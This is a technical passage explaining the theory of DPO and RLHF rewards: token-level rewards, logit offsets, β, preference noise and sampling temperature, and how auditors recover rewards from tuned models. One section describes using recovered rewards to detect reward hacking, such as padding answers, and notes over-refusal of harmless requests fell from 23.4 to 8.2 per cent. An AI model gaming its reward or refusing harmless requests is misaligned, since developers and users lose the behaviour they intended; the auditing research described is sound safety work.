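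The term f(x) does not affect the optimal policy, but it can affect how easily an algorithm finds that policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note that large prompt-dependent offsets can make the training signal noisy in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. Developers therefore subtract an estimate of the offset, a step that DPO does not need.

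### Rewards for individual tokens

DPO treats a whole response as one action, whereas *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action. The state s is the prompt together with the tokens so far, and choosing token a always leads to the longer text s'. Rewards are not discounted, and the soft value is zero once the response ends.

Applying the soft Bellman equations to the reward r + β log π_ref gives

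β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The right side is the reward plus a potential shaping term, with potential −V. Potential shaping therefore takes the place of f(x). Along a complete response, the intermediate values cancel:

Σ_t β log( π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_0)

Two responses to the same prompt share V(s_0), so it cancels when we compare them, and we recover the DPO formula. DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward up to shaping.

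Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also suggest that DPO learns which tokens make a response good or bad. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and turned the entry-level job into a management position. Both errors stood out in a trained model's log-ratios, which changed little for the other tokens. They present this as a qualitative observation.

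These log-ratios do not show when the reward arrives. Each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so any token-level reward is equivalent to a single reward at the end. Let G(s) be the reward earned on the way to s. Shaping the reward with the potential h = G before the end and h = 0 at the end makes every earlier reward zero and gives the last token the total. The model's probabilities, and therefore its log-ratios, stay the same. A wrong salary gets a low log-ratio whether the reward arrives at that token or at the end, because it lowers the response's expected total reward.

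Reading rewards from a language model's internal scores is less reliable. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't determine this offset.

Some methods nevertheless treat the logits as a soft Q-function and calculate each token's reward as Q(s,a) − V(s'). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the result an endogenous reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the logits must be the soft Q-function because both solve the same fitting problem, but logits with a different offset solve it equally well. Adding 5 to all the logits in one state raises the inferred reward of every token there by 5 and lowers the preceding token's reward by 5. *Beyond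 Imitation* (2025) instead chooses a baseline explicitly when it constructs token rewards from a fine-tuned model.

A model's log probability can also mislead if a developer uses it as a reward without the matching entropy bonus. The reward log π reproduces the policy π when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. With a smaller weight, the same reward favours more predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this triviality bias and corrects it using a general model alongside a specialised one.

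### Penalty coefficient, preference noise and sampling temperature

Three quantities control randomness at different stages:

- The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the reference policy.
- The noise scale η describes how inconsistently people compare responses. They prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/η).
- The sampling temperature τ, described earlier, changes how random a finished model's text is.

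In the two-response example, the log odds of the second response are the sum of a contribution from the reference and one from the reward:

| Setting | From the reference | From the reward | Total log odds | Probability of the second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.200 |
| Trained at β = 1 | −1.39 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.649 |
| Trained at β = 1, sampled at τ = 0.5 | −2.77 | 4 | 1.23 | 0.773 |
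| Trained at β = 0.5 | −1.39 | 4 | 2.61 | 0.932 |

Halving β doubles only the reward's contribution, while halving the sampling temperature also doubles the contribution of the reference, which here favours the first response. An observer who thought the third row came from a model trained at β = 0.5 would infer a reward advantage of 1.31 instead of 2.

Someone with access to both the trained model and the reference can calculate the last row without retraining. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* gives the formula

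log p(y|x) = λ log π(y|x) + (1 − λ) log π_ref(y|x) + a constant

If π was trained at β, p is the policy for β/λ. With λ = 2, the example's log odds are 2 × 0.61 + 1.39 = 2.61, as in the table. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses values of λ above 1 in distillation and finds that the student sometimes outperforms its teacher.

These distillation methods apply the formula to one token at a time. The result generally differs from retraining on whole responses at β/λ, because the token-by-token calculation ignores how the change affects the value of later tokens. Sampling temperature has the same limitation. Suppose a model starts with token A 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, and otherwise gives the single response B, so the three responses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Applying τ = 0.5 to whole responses squares and rescales these probabilities,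 which gives a 53 per cent chance of starting with A, but applying it to each token gives 69 per cent.

The usual DPO formula assumes a noise scale of 1. If the true scale is η, DPO with coefficient β produces the policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/(βη)), so the effective coefficient is βη. In the example, people with η = 1 prefer the second response 88 per cent of the time. If they chose more carefully, with η = 0.5, they would prefer it 98 per cent of the time, and DPO at β = 1 would raise its probability to 0.932 instead of 0.649.

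By the scaling argument, the labels alone cannot determine η. Comparing them with a model trained on the same reward at β would reveal only the ratio β/η.

The sampling temperature can also affect how training methods compare. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. At a sampling temperature of 0, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61 per cent of the time and the PPO model's about 57 per cent. As the temperature rose, the PPO model's performance could fall to that of the base model, while the DPO model's fell much less. Changes in the reward or β cannot explain the differences between temperatures, because the trained models stayed the same.

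### Recovering rewards from trained models

If an auditor can compute a model's probabilities and those of its reference, the log-ratio gives the reward, up to scale and a function of the prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *IR³* how to estimate the log-ratio from sampled responses alone. For each prompt, they collect one response from the tuned model and four from the model before RLHF, then train a network to pick out the tuned model's response.

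By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response came from the tuned model is proportional to

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) cancels because it is the same for all five responses. The ideal network therefore scores each response as r/β plus any function of the prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove that the method cannot determine this function. Their derivation starts with β and later drops it, so the recovered reward is in units of β.

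To test the method, they tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both gave the same response in a pair the higher score 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, which its results do not support. Using 50,000 training pairs instead of 5,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but using 100,000 did not raise it further.

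Rank correlation does not test the scale. A correlation across different prompts also depends on the undetermined function of the prompt, so agreement within each prompt is a better test.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose their responses over those of the original tuned models in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected if the models were identical. Because the recovered reward is in units of β, training on it should use a penalty coefficient of 1. Some training software avoids the need to match the coefficient to the reward's scale by adjusting the coefficient until the KL divergence reaches a target. Rescaling the reward then rescales the coefficient too.

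This work aims to find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by padding its answers. Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward into contributions from interpretable features and flag the features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of hacking. Penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. By the theorem, however, a feature that depends only on the prompt can have any weight, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt. Comparing contributions across prompts could therefore flag such a feature for no good reason.

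Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They pair a response from a tuned model with one from its baseline and treat the tuned model's response as preferred, using the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed noise scale. Bayes' rule supports using this model if the baseline is the reference policy, because the probability that y₁ rather than y₂ came from the tuned model is then σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β). The correct noise scale is therefore β, and any other value rescales the estimated reward.

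Their reward is a weighted sum of response features and does not depend on the prompt. This removes the undetermined f(x), but it is a substantive assumption, because the answer "yes" can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. They also assume in advance that the weights are probably close to zero, which affects the scale when data are scarce.

Bou and colleagues tuned models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, then inferred the reward in five rounds, with new data in each. Training a model on the first round's reward produced repetitive, broken text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. For models tuned to be helpful, the inferred reward picked out the tuned model's response about 73 per cent of the time.

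The distribution narrows only because more data reduce statistical uncertainty. The paper interprets the narrowing as evidence that it is resolving the non-identifiability of the reward, but the fixed noise scale and the prompt-free reward had already removed that non-identifiability by assumption.

Other researchers use recovered rewards to train new models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log-ratio of a teacher's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning as a reward for a different student. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines such a reward with a verifier's score for each complete response. It standardizes both signals across the responses to each prompt, then measures their correlation.

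| Work | Scale of the reward | Prompt-dependent term |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | In units of β | Undetermined |
| Bou and colleagues | Set by a fixed noise scale | Excluded by assumption |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* | Known up to a positive factor | Undetermined |
| *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* | Standardised within each prompt | Removed by subtracting the average |

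The theorem allows only one scale factor for all prompts, so behaviour shows whether one prompt's reward differences are larger than another's. Standardising rewards within each prompt discards this information, so a difference of 2 between two responses to one prompt looks the same as a difference of 0.02 between two responses to another.

### Incomplete training and missing responses

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum. If training stops early, the log-ratio still gives a reward for which the model's policy is optimal, but this may not be the reward the developers used. Suppose the second response in the example has reached a probability of only 0.4. At β = 1, an observer would infer a reward advantage of 0.98 instead of 2. For a single prompt, using β = 2.04 would recover the correct advantage. But if training has progressed further on some prompts than on others,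 no single value of β can correct the error.

In practice, training falls short of the optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using a known reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The exact solution has the highest reward possible for its divergence, so the PPO models cannot have reached it.

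Preference data also cover only a tiny share of possible responses. Suppose that a reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and people compare only the first two. If the second has a reward advantage of 2 and β = 1, DPO fixes the odds between these two at 1.85 but leaves the third response's probability undetermined:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
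|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Trained model, one possibility | 0.176 | 0.324 | 0.500 |
| Trained model, another possibility | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.900 |

Both trained models fit the comparisons perfectly. In the last row, though, the preferred response is less likely than under the reference, and the model nearly always gives a response that nobody evaluated.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain why something similar happens in practice. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative unless the two policies are identical. Developers often fit the reference policy to the preferred responses. Training must then lower the average log probability of those responses and move probability to responses outside the data. In the paper's experiment, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses both fell,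 while the gap between them grew.

Searching for highly rated responses can expose errors in these poorly covered regions. In the same paper, the researchers used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step to look for the most probable complete one. With five candidates instead of one, the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent. With more candidates, summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the paper attributes to over-optimising an imperfect reward.

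How an auditor samples responses can create further gaps. Bou and colleagues used continuations of about 20 tokens and a common sampling method that excludes the least likely tokens at each step. Such short samples reveal little about a model's behaviour later in a long answer. Excluding tokens gives some responses zero probability and raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens by a factor that varies from state to state, which distorts the inferred reward. Auditors can avoid this distortion by sampling at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens, or by computing the probabilities of complete responses directly when they have access to both models.
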